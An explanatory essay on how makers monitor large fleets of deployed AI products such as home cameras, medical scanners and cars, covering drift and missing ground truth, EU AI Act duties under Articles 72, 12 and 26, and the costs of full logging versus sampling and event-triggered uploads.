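# Monitoring large fleets of AI products when every unit cannot be watched

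## What does it mean to monitor a fleet of AI products?

Monitoring a fleet of AI products means gathering evidence about how the copies of a product behave once people are using them, and acting on it. These products are physical objects with a trained model inside, such as self-driving cars, hospital scanners that mark suspected tumours, phones, toys and vacuum cleaners. Makers test them before selling them, but each copy then runs in a different place, on data that nobody selected for it, and often where the maker can't access it. Engineers can follow every copy when a company has sold a few dozen, but once it has sold millions they have to decide what they want to know and how little data they need to find it out.

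### One camera in a million homes

Suppose a company makes a home security camera and a million households buy one. Software in the camera labels every clip that contains movement as "person", "animal", "vehicle" or "parcel", and alerts the household when the label is "person". Each deployed camera, with its software, is a unit, and all million cameras together are the fleet. The provider, or maker, is the company that developed the AI system, or had it developed, and sells it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system, such as a shop that mounts the camera above its till or a hospital that uses an AI scanner. A family with a camera on the porch is an owner rather than a deployer.

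Post-market monitoring, which the law requires of some providers, means systematically collecting and reviewing experience with a product after sale. Much of this information is telemetry, the data that a unit automatically sends to its maker. The camera's telemetry could range from a daily message with the software version and the number of alerts to every clip it records. A common compromise is the event-triggered upload, in which the unit sends data only when a set condition occurs, such as the owner marking an alert as wrong or, in a car, an airbag firing.

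Telemetry alone does not usually settle whether a label was right. That requires ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome against which to check the output. If the camera labels a clip "person" when it was a dog on the lawn, the only person who knows may be the owner who looked out of the window. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists missing ground truth among the standard obstacles: the correct answers arrive late, never arrive, or become impossible to obtain because of an intervention. For example, if an alert leads the owner to switch on the floodlights and the visitor runs off, nobody will ever learn who it was.

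The same review describes silent failures, in which a system stays available and returns valid outputs while its accuracy gets worse. For example, a camera that labels burglars "animal" is harder to spot than a dead camera, because from the outside it looks like a camera with nothing to report.

One common reason for such a decline is drift, a change over time in the data a system meets or in how well it performs. Naveed and colleagues distinguish several kinds. Feature drift is a change in the inputs. When the first snow falls, gardens no longer look like the pictures the model learned from, though the correct labels stay the same. Concept drift is a change in the link between input and correct answer. If the camera had a "courier" label and the courier firm switched from brown jackets to blue, the correct label for a man in a brown jacket would change. A maker can also watch for changes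 in the outputs, which needs no ground truth, but such a change proves little by itself. Cameras may report fewer people in August because the model has got worse or because people are away on holiday.

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount a product is used. Exposure might be measured in miles for a car, scans for a scanner, or clips for a camera. Suppose two cameras each produce ten false alarms in a 30-day month. One faces a busy street and handles 400 clips a day, so its error rate is below 0.1% (10 of 12,000 clips). The other faces a back garden and handles five clips a day, so its error rate is nearly 7% (10 of 150 clips). A maker that receives only the count of false alarms would rate the two cameras the same.

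### Four aims that need different data

The maker may want to notice a new kind of failure, estimate how often failures occur, find their cause, or identify which unit is faulty.

The maker of a home camera can discover a new kind of failure from a single case. If one owner sends in a clip of a kangaroo labeled "person", the maker knows that the failure exists, but not whether it happens once a year or every night. The more homes the maker hears from, the sooner it is likely to learn of a rare failure, but it doesn't need a file on each camera to do so.

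To estimate how often failures occur, the maker needs a count of failures and the amount of use that count covers, either for the whole fleet or for a fair sample of it. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 clips, drawn at random with the owners' consent, and find 300 wrong labels. The error rate is about 3%, regardless of which homes the clips came from.

Engineers looking for the cause of a failure want detailed records of a few dozen cases. They want the original video, the software version, the lighting, the chip temperature and what happened in the seconds before, so that they can reproduce the error on a bench. Twenty complete records are often more useful to them than a million daily counts.

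Finding a faulty unit is a different task because it always requires data on individual units. Suppose moisture gets behind one camera's lens, and the camera now gets every second clip wrong. In a fleet of a million equally busy cameras with a 3% error rate, this shifts the average by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, which is too small to show up in any fleet-wide figure. Looking for such faults across the whole fleet is per-unit monitoring, which means collecting and analysing operating data from every unit so that the maker can judge each one separately. The data does not always have to leave the unit. A camera could compare the sharpness of its picture with a factory reference and show its owner a warning without sending anything to anyone.

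A maker that only wants to discover, count and explain failures can therefore leave most of its cameras alone most of the time.

### Where the computing happens

A chatbot that runs on its provider's servers is the easy case, because every message and reply passes through those servers. The provider can log all of this traffic in one format, change the model for everybody on the same day, and look up a particular conversation, within the limits of the law and its own privacy promises.

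A product that computes locally has no such place. Apple's *HomeKit camera security*, a page from the company's security guide, describes one example. When a camera detects motion, it sends the clip over the home network to an Apple device in the house, which acts as a hub. The hub decrypts the video, analyses the frames and, if it finds a significant event, encrypts the clip again before uploading it to Apple's servers. The keys are end-to-end encrypted, so Apple cannot watch the video it stores. Because the analysis runs on the hub, the unit to monitor is the hub and its software rather than the camera.

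Almost all published knowledge about monitoring comes from centrally run systems such as chatbots. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, only one dealt with monitoring at the "edge" (computing on the device itself), and it covered machine learning in safety-critical systems. Even for centrally run systems, the evidence is thin. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine had evaluated it in live production. Hardly anyone has published a test of whether methods that work when all the data sits in one company's data centre also work across a million devices in people's homes.

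It also matters whether the units are alike. If all million cameras run the same version of the same model, a failure in one home is good evidence about the others, and engineers can study it on any camera in the laboratory. However, *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), a paper on industrial devices, draws on earlier work by Cidon and colleagues, who found that one model can give noticeably different predictions on different devices because of lower-level differences such as image signal processing, the steps that turn raw sensor readings into a picture. According to the same paper, embedded hardware can stay in service for more than five years where reliability counts. A camera that has been on sale that long may well exist in several hardware versions under the same product name.

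On-device adaptation, in which a unit's model keeps learning after sale, makes units differ more, so a finding about one unit is weaker evidence about another. Face recognition in Apple's system is close to this. Each hub compares visitors with its own household's names and pictures, which come from earlier video or, if the owner agrees, from the owner's photo library. Two hubs with the same software can therefore label the same visitor differently, and both labels can be correct.

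### Why tests before sale are not enough

A fleet needs monitoring partly because it can produce errors too rare to show up reliably in testing. Suppose a maker tests its AI camera on 100,000 clips, and one kind of error occurs once in ten million clips. The test will almost certainly miss the error, but a million cameras that each handle 20 clips a day will produce it about twice a day.

Conditions also differ from the ones the maker had in mind. Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* (2026) reported the complaints of an Australian who uses Google's AI with home cameras. The software kept labelling cats as raccoons, which do not live wild in Australia, even though the owner had given Australia as the location. It also labelled kangaroos and wallabies as people. It recognised kangaroos some of the time, so a test with a handful of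 kangaroo clips might have missed the problem. The owner could tell which labels were wrong, but this is one user's account and can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen.

Conditions also change after the test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists three ways this happens: the data shifts, users change their behaviour in response to what the system does, and people find uses that nobody planned. With the camera, for example, a new housing estate could go up across the road, owners who have had too many false alarms could stop reading the alerts, and a parent could use it as a baby monitor.

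The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which deals with general-purpose AI, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between performance in tests and in real use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. The general lesson probably applies to cameras and cars too, although the study didn't cover them, because a test set is always a selection. The size of the gap for any given product can be measured only with data from use.

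### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which describes why such data is hard to get. It draws on a literature review and three online workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. One workshop was for 33 people from federal agencies, one was for 26 specialists from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 participants. About 200 of the experts came from outside government. For the review, staff started with 23 papers and followed the citations until they had 87. The report sorts the statements from the workshops and papers into themes. It lists the obstacles that experts describe, but does not measure how serious each one is or how many companies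 face it.

Their definition of monitoring covers any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", such as tracking, evaluation, data collection or information gathering, once a system is at least partly in operation. It excludes studies of the wider economy or of how many people adopt AI. Under this definition, a yearly check of 500 cameras is monitoring just as much as a live feed from all of them.

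Participants repeatedly raised the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring". They said that costs rise when a person has to check the outputs, and thought that some organisations may skip monitoring because of the expense. They also asked how anyone could review system logs without intruding on users' privacy. The literature that Rao and colleagues cite lends this concern some support: activity logs may hold personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and timestamps and details of activity can help an outsider identify a user even when the log doesn't name them.

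Participants also complained of a lack of good ground truth. According to one paper in the review, correct labels are often delayed, costly or unavailable after deployment, which makes it hard to tell when a model has gone stale. Participants reported trouble with fragmented logs across distributed infrastructure, where the parts of a system run separately and their records are hard to combine. Another cited author adds that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every part at the same instant.

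NIST AI 800-4 mainly addresses generative AI, which produces text or images, but describes its concepts as relevant to other kinds. This focus affects how far each obstacle applies to a fleet of devices. A chatbot's essay may have no single correct answer to check against. The camera's output does have one, but checking it requires knowing what was in somebody's garden. Fragmented logs seem a bigger problem for devices than for servers, because the logs are spread across a million homes and belong to a million different people. The workshops also raised a question that applies directly to household products, and Rao and colleagues leave it open: at what point is an AI feature in a commercial product so minor a change that nobody needs to monitor it?

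### Four sources of evidence

For the camera, as for any fleet, the maker has four sources to draw on.

- Full logs are complete operating records from every unit. They come closest to serving all four aims, though without ground truth even a full log can leave the maker guessing, and they ask the most of networks, budgets and owners' privacy.
- Samples are detailed records from some units, or from some moments in the life of each. The maker might collect every clip from 2,000 volunteers, or one clip in 10,000 from everybody.
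- Totals computed on devices leave the video where it is. Each camera counts its own alerts and the corrections its owner made, and the maker receives results from which it works out figures for the fleet. Engineers call this federated analytics.
- Reports are accounts of particular failures from owners, deployers, repairers or journalists. An authority may receive them one at a time or through aggregate reporting, that is, as counts and trends or as a pool of single reports in which to look for patterns. They need no connection to the device: the owner of a camera that has never been online can still pick up the telephone.

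## Does the law require data from every unit?

The law probably does not require data from every unit. The closest law is the European Union's 2024 AI Act, whose Article 72 requires some makers to monitor their products after sale. Its wording can be read to allow samples and reports as well as full logs. Many products, including cars, fall outside this requirement, and the United States has no similar general duty.

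### What Article 72 asks of a maker

Article 72 applies only to "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as biometric identification, education and law enforcement. An AI scanner that marks suspected tumours would normally qualify as a medical device. The home camera that tells parcels from dogs probably wouldn't be high-risk.

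The European Commission's *Article 72* reproduces the legal text as amended in July 2026. Providers must set up monitoring that is "proportionate to the nature of the AI technologies and the risks" of the system. They must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout the lifetime of their systems. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, and it must allow the provider to evaluate "continuous compliance" with the Act's technical requirements. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, include risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

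A strict regulator could read this as requiring data from nearly everywhere the product is used. "Actively" means that a maker can't just wait for complaints, and the reference to a system's lifetime means that the duty continues after sales end. Above all, it is hard to evaluate the continuous compliance of a scanner without data from it. If a maker has sold 2,000 scanners but receives results from only 100, all in large city hospitals, it has little basis for claiming that the software is still accurate in a rural clinic with older patients and an older X-ray machine.

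A maker's lawyer would start from the word "proportionate". Article 72 requires the data to be relevant but not complete, and it neither sets a minimum number of units nor mentions telemetry. It also allows for data from deployers, so the legislators accepted that others would hold some of the evidence first. The maker only has to be able to evaluate compliance, and a fair sample allows that as long as the units are alike. The 100 scanners fall short because they are all in the same sort of hospital. If the maker had drawn them from every sort of clinic, they might well be enough.

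The lawyer's reading fits the text better. *Recital 155*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, states that providers should be able to learn from experience with their systems and take corrective action in time. To do that, they need to discover, count and explain failures, which doesn't require data from every unit. Reports alone would hardly be enough, though, because a provider that only waits for them isn't collecting data "actively". Recital 155 also singles out systems that continue to "learn" after sale, and the case for wider collection is much stronger for those systems.

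The monitoring duty has been vague since the Commission's first proposal in 2021, where it was Article 61. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, analysed it as a form of auditing, in which somebody checks behaviour against a predefined baseline. They welcomed the proposal on the whole but asked the legislators to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria. The legislators have not done so for monitoring, and five years later there is still no published figure for how many scanners a "proportionate" plan has to cover. Mökander and colleagues also pointed out that some of the Act's requirements concern the conduct of organisations and others the technical properties of a system. Article 72 mostly concerns conduct, so an authority can check compliance by asking for the maker's plan and for evidence that the maker followed it, without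 inspecting individual units.

### A log in every unit, but not a copy at the maker

The Act's logging rules come closest to per-unit monitoring. Under Article 12, every high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an annotated copy, the logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, support the maker's post-market monitoring, and let deployers monitor operation. For a product that computes locally, this means that each unit must be able to keep a log, but not that it must send the log anywhere.

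The maker largely decides what goes into the log. The Act sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a railway station. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what other systems should record. The institute suggests drift detection as one way to serve the monitoring purpose. A scanner's log could therefore hold every image or just a daily count, but a maker that chose the count would have to explain how it expects to investigate a failure.

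Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the product's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. If a hospital's scanners write their logs to the hospital's server, the hospital has to keep them and the maker may never see them. Six months is also short for some products. A tumour that the AI missed may come to light two years later, after the hospital has deleted the log that would explain the miss. One could argue that a longer period is "appropriate" for such a scanner, but the Act doesn't give a figure beyond the six-month minimum.

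Deployers also have to pass on what they learn. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to monitor the system according to the maker's instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the maker. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the maker or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using it. They have further reporting duties after serious incidents. Since the maker writes the instructions, it has some influence over what hospitals look for, and could, for instance, ask radiologists to note every case in which they overruled the AI.

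A family using an AI toy at home is not a deployer, so it doesn't have to monitor the toy, keep its log or report its mistakes. If the toy stores its log locally and the maker has no access, neither Article 19 nor Article 26 requires anyone to keep it. The maker of a high-risk toy would still have its monitoring duty under Article 72, but would have to get its data another way, perhaps from volunteers.

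Police use leaves another gap. The duty to monitor does not cover "sensitive operational data" of law-enforcement authorities, and those authorities don't have to share it with the maker. The maker of a face-recognition system may therefore never learn how it performed in real investigations. However, police forces that use AI to identify people in recorded footage must document each use and report every year to the market surveillance and data protection authorities, leaving out sensitive operational data. The Act expressly allows these reports to aggregate several deployments.

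### What changed in 2026, and when the duties start

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 72*, gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans and a list of what each plan must contain. The Omnibus removed that power. The Commission must now publish guidance, with an optional template for makers, by 2 September 2027.

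In recital 41 of the Omnibus, the European Union gives flexibility as a reason for replacing the binding list with guidance, since makers can then tailor monitoring to their own organisation. This is an advantage, because a plan written for scanners on a hospital network would be a poor fit for a product that never goes online. But the binding list was the obvious place to settle whether monitoring a sample of units is enough, because courts don't have to accept the answer that guidance recommends.

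It is less clear when Article 72 starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the technical requirements and most duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 72.

| Rule | Start or due date |
|---|---|
| Monitoring by makers (Article 72) | 2 August 2026 on paper |
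| Classification, logging, log-keeping and deployers' duties (Articles 6, 12, 19 and 26), for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules, for products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, treats Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026, even for products such as medical devices. The wording gives some support for this. The original start-date clause, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, delayed the classification of products "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, and monitoring would have been one of those obligations. The new clause delays only the three sections. Read literally, the amendment brought the monitoring duty forward by a year, although it was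 supposed to give makers more time.

 

Regulators are unlikely to enforce Article 72 that way, because it has nothing to apply to until the classification rules start. In a working paper on the 2025 proposal, the Council of the EU reasoned that no AI system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. The technical requirements that a maker would evaluate its product against don't apply yet either. On this view, which seems the better one, the maker of an AI scanner doesn't need a monitoring plan under the AI Act before August 2028.

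The Act will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its maker significantly changes the design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Because hardware can stay in service for years, part of a fleet may never come under Article 72.

### Cars, machinery and medical devices

Article 72 applies to products in Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices, but not to products in Section B, to which only a handful of the Act's articles apply. Section B contains the EU's vehicle-approval laws, along with those for aircraft, railways and marine equipment. The legislators chose to amend those laws directly, and the Act's full title, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists two regulations on motor vehicles among them.

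The maker of a self-driving car therefore has no duty under Article 72, though vehicle law has its own reporting rules. The European Union expects the laws in Section B to include requirements that match Articles 8 to 15 of the Act "in due course". Those articles cover logging but not post-market monitoring.

The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 72 and the rules on log-keeping and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of an AI-controlled robot arm will then have a monitoring duty modelled on Article 72, while any such duty for the maker of a self-driving car has to come from vehicle law.

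Makers of medical devices had to do much of this before the AI Act existed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Devices Regulation, requires manufacturers to run a surveillance system that suits the device's risk class and gathers data actively and systematically over its lifetime. The wording is close to that of Article 72, but the surveillance plan is more concrete. It must cover incident records, trends, complaints, user feedback, technical literature and public information about similar devices. It must also include indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. For all but the lowest-risk devices, manufacturers must write periodic safety reports that include sales volume, as well as a rough measure of exposure based on an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often they use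 it.

None of this requires a data feed from each scanner. The Regulation does address individual units through the identifiers that manufacturers put on device labels, which can include a serial or lot number. A manufacturer may therefore have to trace a particular scanner for a recall without having to know how well it performed last week.

Article 72 allows device makers to build AI monitoring into their existing surveillance plan if this gives equivalent protection. They would probably have to add to the plan, because complaints and incident records are a poor way to detect silent failures, such as a scanner that begins to miss a few more tumours. Detecting these failures requires performance data checked against later diagnoses, at least from a sample of hospitals. The Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 where it will relax the Act's requirements for Section A products whose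 own laws protect people equally well. It can relax the rules on logging and log-keeping, but not Article 72.

In the United States, duties depend on the type of product. The Food and Drug Administration can order surveillance studies for certain higher-risk medical devices, and companies must report certain crashes of automated cars. Makers of consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they obtain information pointing to a defect that could create a substantial hazard, but they don't have to collect operating data to look for one. NIST's 2026 report on monitoring is not binding. An American maker of an AI toy can therefore comply with federal product-safety law without any telemetry, as long as it acts on what it learns.

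### Is "the system" the product type or each copy?

Article 72 requires makers to evaluate the compliance of "AI systems". Good evidence about the fleet is enough if "system" means a product type, but if each copy is a system, the maker must be able to account for the compliance of every scanner.

The best clue to whether "system" means a product type or a single copy is in recital 39 of the EU's Omnibus, on the grace period for older products. If a maker lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline, it can go on selling others of the same "type and model" under the old rules, as long as the design stays the same. The recital refers to an "individual unit of the high-risk AI system", which makes sense only if the system is the type. But the legislators wrote this for the grace period, and elsewhere they clearly use "system" to mean the copy. For example, a hospital that has to "suspend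 the use of that system" switches off only its own scanner.

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, the philosopher Ferrario (2026) argues that the Act has a test for whether a system remains the same over time, but none for whether two copies are the same system at a given moment. The test over time is "substantial modification", a change that the maker did not plan in the original conformity assessment (the check before sale) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. After such a change, the law treats the system as a new one that needs a new assessment. For comparing copies, the Act mostly relies on product laws, which deal with whole products rather than the AI inside them and don't help with AI that isn't part of a regulated product.

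In one of his examples, a company has licensed emergency triage software to twelve healthcare institutions. During an outbreak, more older patients arrive at one hospital. The company retrains the model overnight for about a month, and the hospital's own engineers make further changes without the company's oversight. Accuracy stays stable, but many clinicians think they now have a substantially different product. If somebody then finds a fault there, an authority has to decide whether the other institutions have the same fault, and good results from the others may prove nothing about this hospital's version.

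Ferrario proposes that two systems are the same at a given time if they have the same function and the same commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and meet those commitments to the same measured level. He would sort the levels into a few bands so that small fluctuations don't make two systems count as different. He presents this as a conceptual aid and has not tried it on a real product.

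When units learn separately, applying his test across a whole fleet means monitoring every unit, because showing that two scanners are in the same band today requires measuring both. The maker therefore couldn't cite the sameness of its units as a reason for not measuring them.

Makers may be able to collect less data, because planned changes don't count as substantial modifications. A maker could limit what each unit can learn and test the product at those limits before sale. Units that stayed within the limits would legally remain the same system, even as their models came to differ. The maker would then mainly need to know whether a unit had crossed a limit, which the unit's own software could often check. The logging rule supports this approach, since logs must help identify substantial modifications. However, Ferrario considers it untenable to expect makers to foresee every permissible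 change, and tests at the limits can miss bad combinations between them.

If a unit crosses its limits and no longer complies as a result, it is arguably a new system that nobody has assessed. A maker of 2,000 learning scanners could then have one uncertified scanner among them, and a sample of 100 would probably not include it.

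## What would it cost to collect and check every unit's data?

Collecting all the video from a million home cameras that each record an hour a day, and having an AI model check it, would cost between about $40 and $730 per camera a year. The low end is affordable for a product with a subscription. Self-driving cars produce so much more data that transmission alone could cost over $1,000 per car a year. But for many products, the hardest thing to get is the correct answer to compare the output with, and a bigger budget often can't produce it any sooner.

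### From the camera to the data centre

If each camera records at 2 megabits per second, an hour of footage takes up 900 megabytes, and the fleet produces 900 terabytes a day. Recording is the cheap part, because a 64-gigabyte memory card holds about ten weeks of this footage and the maker pays for the card once.

The camera also needs power for any checks it runs on itself. If a monitoring program adds one watt during the daily hour of recording, a camera on mains power uses about a third of a kilowatt-hour more per year, which costs its owner around ten cents. The extra watt matters more for a camera on battery power. If recording draws two watts, a 20 watt-hour battery lasts ten days without the monitoring program and less than seven with it.

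*PlantD* (2025), which describes software for testing data pipelines, assumes that sending data from a connected car costs $0.20 per gigabyte. Its planning figures are based partly on data from Honda. At that price, sending one camera's data over a mobile network would cost 18 cents a day, and sending the whole fleet's would cost $180,000 a day. Most home cameras use the household's broadband instead, so the maker doesn't pay for transmission, but each owner's connection has to upload 27 gigabytes a month.

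The same study assumes that storage costs one cent per gigabyte per day and that the company keeps raw data for three months. By then the camera fleet's data would fill 81 petabytes and cost $810,000 a day to store. This estimate is probably too high, because one cent a day is about 30 cents a month, and a company that stores petabytes would expect to pay much less. At a tenth of the price, storage would cost $81,000 a day.

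Each camera could instead send only a one-kilobyte daily summary with its software version, the number of alerts and the number of corrections by the owner. The whole fleet would then send one gigabyte a day, which would cost 20 cents.

### Watching the footage

The fleet records a million hours a day. Watching all of it in real time would take 125,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. At an assumed $15 an hour, their wages would total $15 million a day.

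An AI model is far cheaper. Google charges for its Gemini models by the token, a small unit of text, image or sound. By default the models look at one frame of video per second, and each frame is 70 tokens according to Google's *Media resolution* guide, so an hour of video without sound comes to 252,000 tokens. On Google Cloud's price list from the end of November 2026, a million tokens of video cost $0.125 with the cheapest model if the customer can wait for the results. The most expensive Gemini 4 models cost $4.00 per million tokens at the standard rate from 1 December. Checking an hour of video therefore costs between 3 cents and about a dollar. Sound would add about 2 cents at the cheapest rate, and a short written verdict very little.

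| Step | Whole fleet, per day | One camera, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sending all video over a mobile network | $180,000 | $66 |
| Storing it for three months at 1 cent per gigabyte per day | $810,000 | $296 |
| The same storage at a tenth of the price | $81,000 | $30 |
| AI review at the cheapest rate | $31,500 | $12 |
| AI review at the highest standard rate | $1,008,000 | $368 |
| Human review at $15 an hour | $15,000,000 | $5,475 |
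| Sending a one-kilobyte daily summary instead | $0.20 | Under 0.01 cents |

A maker that relies on its customers' broadband, finds cheap storage and uses the cheapest model would pay about $41 per camera a year. Many households already pay that much for cloud recording. With a mobile connection, expensive storage and the most expensive model, the maker would pay $730, several times the price of many home cameras.

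### Why cars are harder

A car with many sensors produces far more data than a home camera. *OODIDA* (2019), which presents a system for analysing data on board connected vehicles, puts the figure at potentially more than 20 gigabytes per vehicle per hour. At the *PlantD* price, 20 gigabytes would cost $4, or $1,460 a year for a car driven one hour a day, not including storing or checking the data. Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*, call collecting everything from such vehicles economically and operationally prohibitive. They also note that transmission and storage costs rise linearly with volume, so a maker can't expect the cost per car to fall much as its fleet grows.

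Real feeds from large numbers of cars therefore contain much less data. *Extracting Insights from Large-Scale Telematics Data for ITS Applications* (2025) describes one that Virginia's transport department obtained from a company that combines data from several carmakers. It contained the time and each car's position, speed and heading, along with events such as hard braking and automatic emergency braking. It covered 24 weeks of driving between August 2021 and July 2022, and 7.42 million trips appeared in both the movement and event records. If a movement record takes 100 bytes and a car sends one every second, an hour of driving produces 360 kilobytes, less than a fifty-thousandth of 20 gigabytes.

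This feed covered millions of trips, but it didn't monitor individual cars because it had no vehicle identifier that would let analysts link two trips by the same car. If one car's emergency brake fired for no reason every Monday, analysts would see a series of apparently unrelated trips with one odd event each. An identifier would have added only a few bytes per record, so data volume can't be the reason for leaving it out.

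### Outputs are cheap and correct answers are not

Suppose 2,000 hospital scanners use AI software to mark suspected tumours, and each processes 50 scans a day. If each result takes one kilobyte to log, the fleet sends 100 megabytes a day, which costs about two cents.

Finding out whether the results were right is much harder. If the software marks a tumour and the doctor also suspects one, a biopsy may confirm or rule it out within weeks. But if the software marks nothing and the radiologist agrees, nobody takes a biopsy. A missed tumour is found only when the patient develops symptoms or has another scan, perhaps two years later and in a different hospital. Even then, the maker learns of it only if somebody connects the diagnosis to the old scan. Most patients with a clear result never get definite confirmation. False alarms therefore tend to be discovered sooner than misses, and a maker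 that counts only confirmed errors will underestimate how many tumours its scanner misses.

The maker could pay radiologists to reread every scan. At five minutes per scan, 100,000 scans a day would occupy more than 1,000 radiologists full-time. Each rereading would still be only a second opinion, because a tumour too faint for the software to detect may also be too faint for a radiologist to see.

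Naveed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources on production monitoring. Fifteen reported missing ground truth as a problem, and eight offered some help with it. The help is mostly proxies, signals that stand in for the correct answer, such as a shift in the inputs or a change in users' behaviour. Proxies can raise false alarms or miss real failures. For example, a scanner may still work well when a new group of patients changes its inputs, or it may get worse while its inputs look the same. Only two of the sources monitored concept drift, probably because it is hard to detect without correct answers.

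Once the maker has confirmed an error, somebody still has to find the cause. Naveed and colleagues found that software now does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the log inspection and fault tracing. Locating the cause among connected components was the most frequently reported challenge, cited in 31 sources. If one investigation takes an engineer a day, a maker with 10,000 error reports a day can't investigate them all, however little it spent collecting them. It has to group similar reports and pick a few from each group to investigate.

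### How event-triggered upload works

Engineers avoid most of these costs by having each unit, such as a home camera, record everything, keep the data briefly and send only a small part of it.

The camera records into a rolling buffer, a fixed amount of memory in which new footage overwrites the oldest once the memory is full. An 8-gigabyte buffer holds about nine days of footage at an hour a day. According to *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021), the more common design for event recorders in cars stopped recording when its memory was full and lost the newest data. Both designs lose data regardless of its value. An earlier version, *The Smart Black Box* (2019), gives each moment of driving a value and a storage cost and uses them to decide what to keep. It has a short buffer, on-board storage that keeps data for days or weeks, and a cloud database that keeps it for months or years.

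While the camera records, its software checks for a trigger, such as the owner marking an alert as wrong or the camera restarting twice within an hour. In Reis and colleagues' car system, the software keeps the latest sensor readings in a cache, and each trigger combines yes-or-no conditions with AND and NOT, for example "more than five people in view AND NOT braking". To save computing power, the software evaluates a trigger only when relevant new data has arrived and a set interval has passed. If any trigger is true, a logger saves the cache and records which triggers fired. Engineers can describe the data they want in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a trigger. In the team's tests, triggers in this restricted format were more consistent and ran faster than code the same model wrote without the restriction.

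The maker also needs to stop one faulty unit from flooding the system with data. IoT FleetWise, a vehicle-data service from Amazon's cloud business AWS that is now closed to new customers, has settings for this. According to AWS, a customer can set a minimum time between collections and choose whether the vehicle collects data every time a condition holds or only the first time.

When a trigger fires, the camera copies 15 megabytes of video from the buffer, covering the 30 seconds before the event and the 30 seconds after it. If 10,000 of the million cameras do this once a day, the fleet sends 150 gigabytes a day instead of 900 terabytes. Transmission then costs $30 a day instead of $180,000, and the engineers still get full-quality video of the moments that interest them.

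Sometimes a minute isn't enough, so the maker also needs a way to request more. AWS's *Upload campaign data* page describes how a customer can force one or more vehicles to upload stored data even when the normal conditions aren't met. If ten owners reported the same fault after a software update, engineers could request the previous day's footage from those ten cameras and, for comparison, from ten cameras without the fault, provided the owners agreed.

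A remote request works only while the footage exists. AWS's *Create data partitions* page warns that overwritten data cannot be recovered. With a nine-day buffer, a complaint that reaches the maker in the third week comes too late to retrieve the footage. A rolling buffer is nearly useless for the scanner, whose misses may emerge after two years, unless the hospital keeps the original scans elsewhere.

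The triggers determine how much this design can reduce the data. *Behavior Forests* (2024) cites earlier work that removed 99.98% of the data by selecting at the source, though that work may not have concerned cars. If a car achieved the same reduction, its 20 gigabytes per hour would shrink to 4 megabytes per hour.

### Failures that set off no trigger

A trigger fires only on conditions its designers specified. If the camera labels a burglar "animal" while the owner is asleep, each of the trigger types in *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) is likely to miss the mistake.

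- Rule-based triggers compare raw signals with thresholds, as when a car's event recorder detects a crash. The camera's temperature, memory and connection are all normal, so no threshold is crossed.
- Semantic triggers respond to a recognisable concept, such as a person near a door. They rely on the camera to recognise the person, which is exactly what it failed to do.
- Error-based triggers respond to a difference between expected and observed behaviour. They need a second source of information to disagree with the model. In a car, the driver can provide one: as *Behavior Forests* describes it, Tesla's "shadow mode" records data when the driver's path differs from the path that the software predicted. The camera has no such comparison while its owner sleeps.

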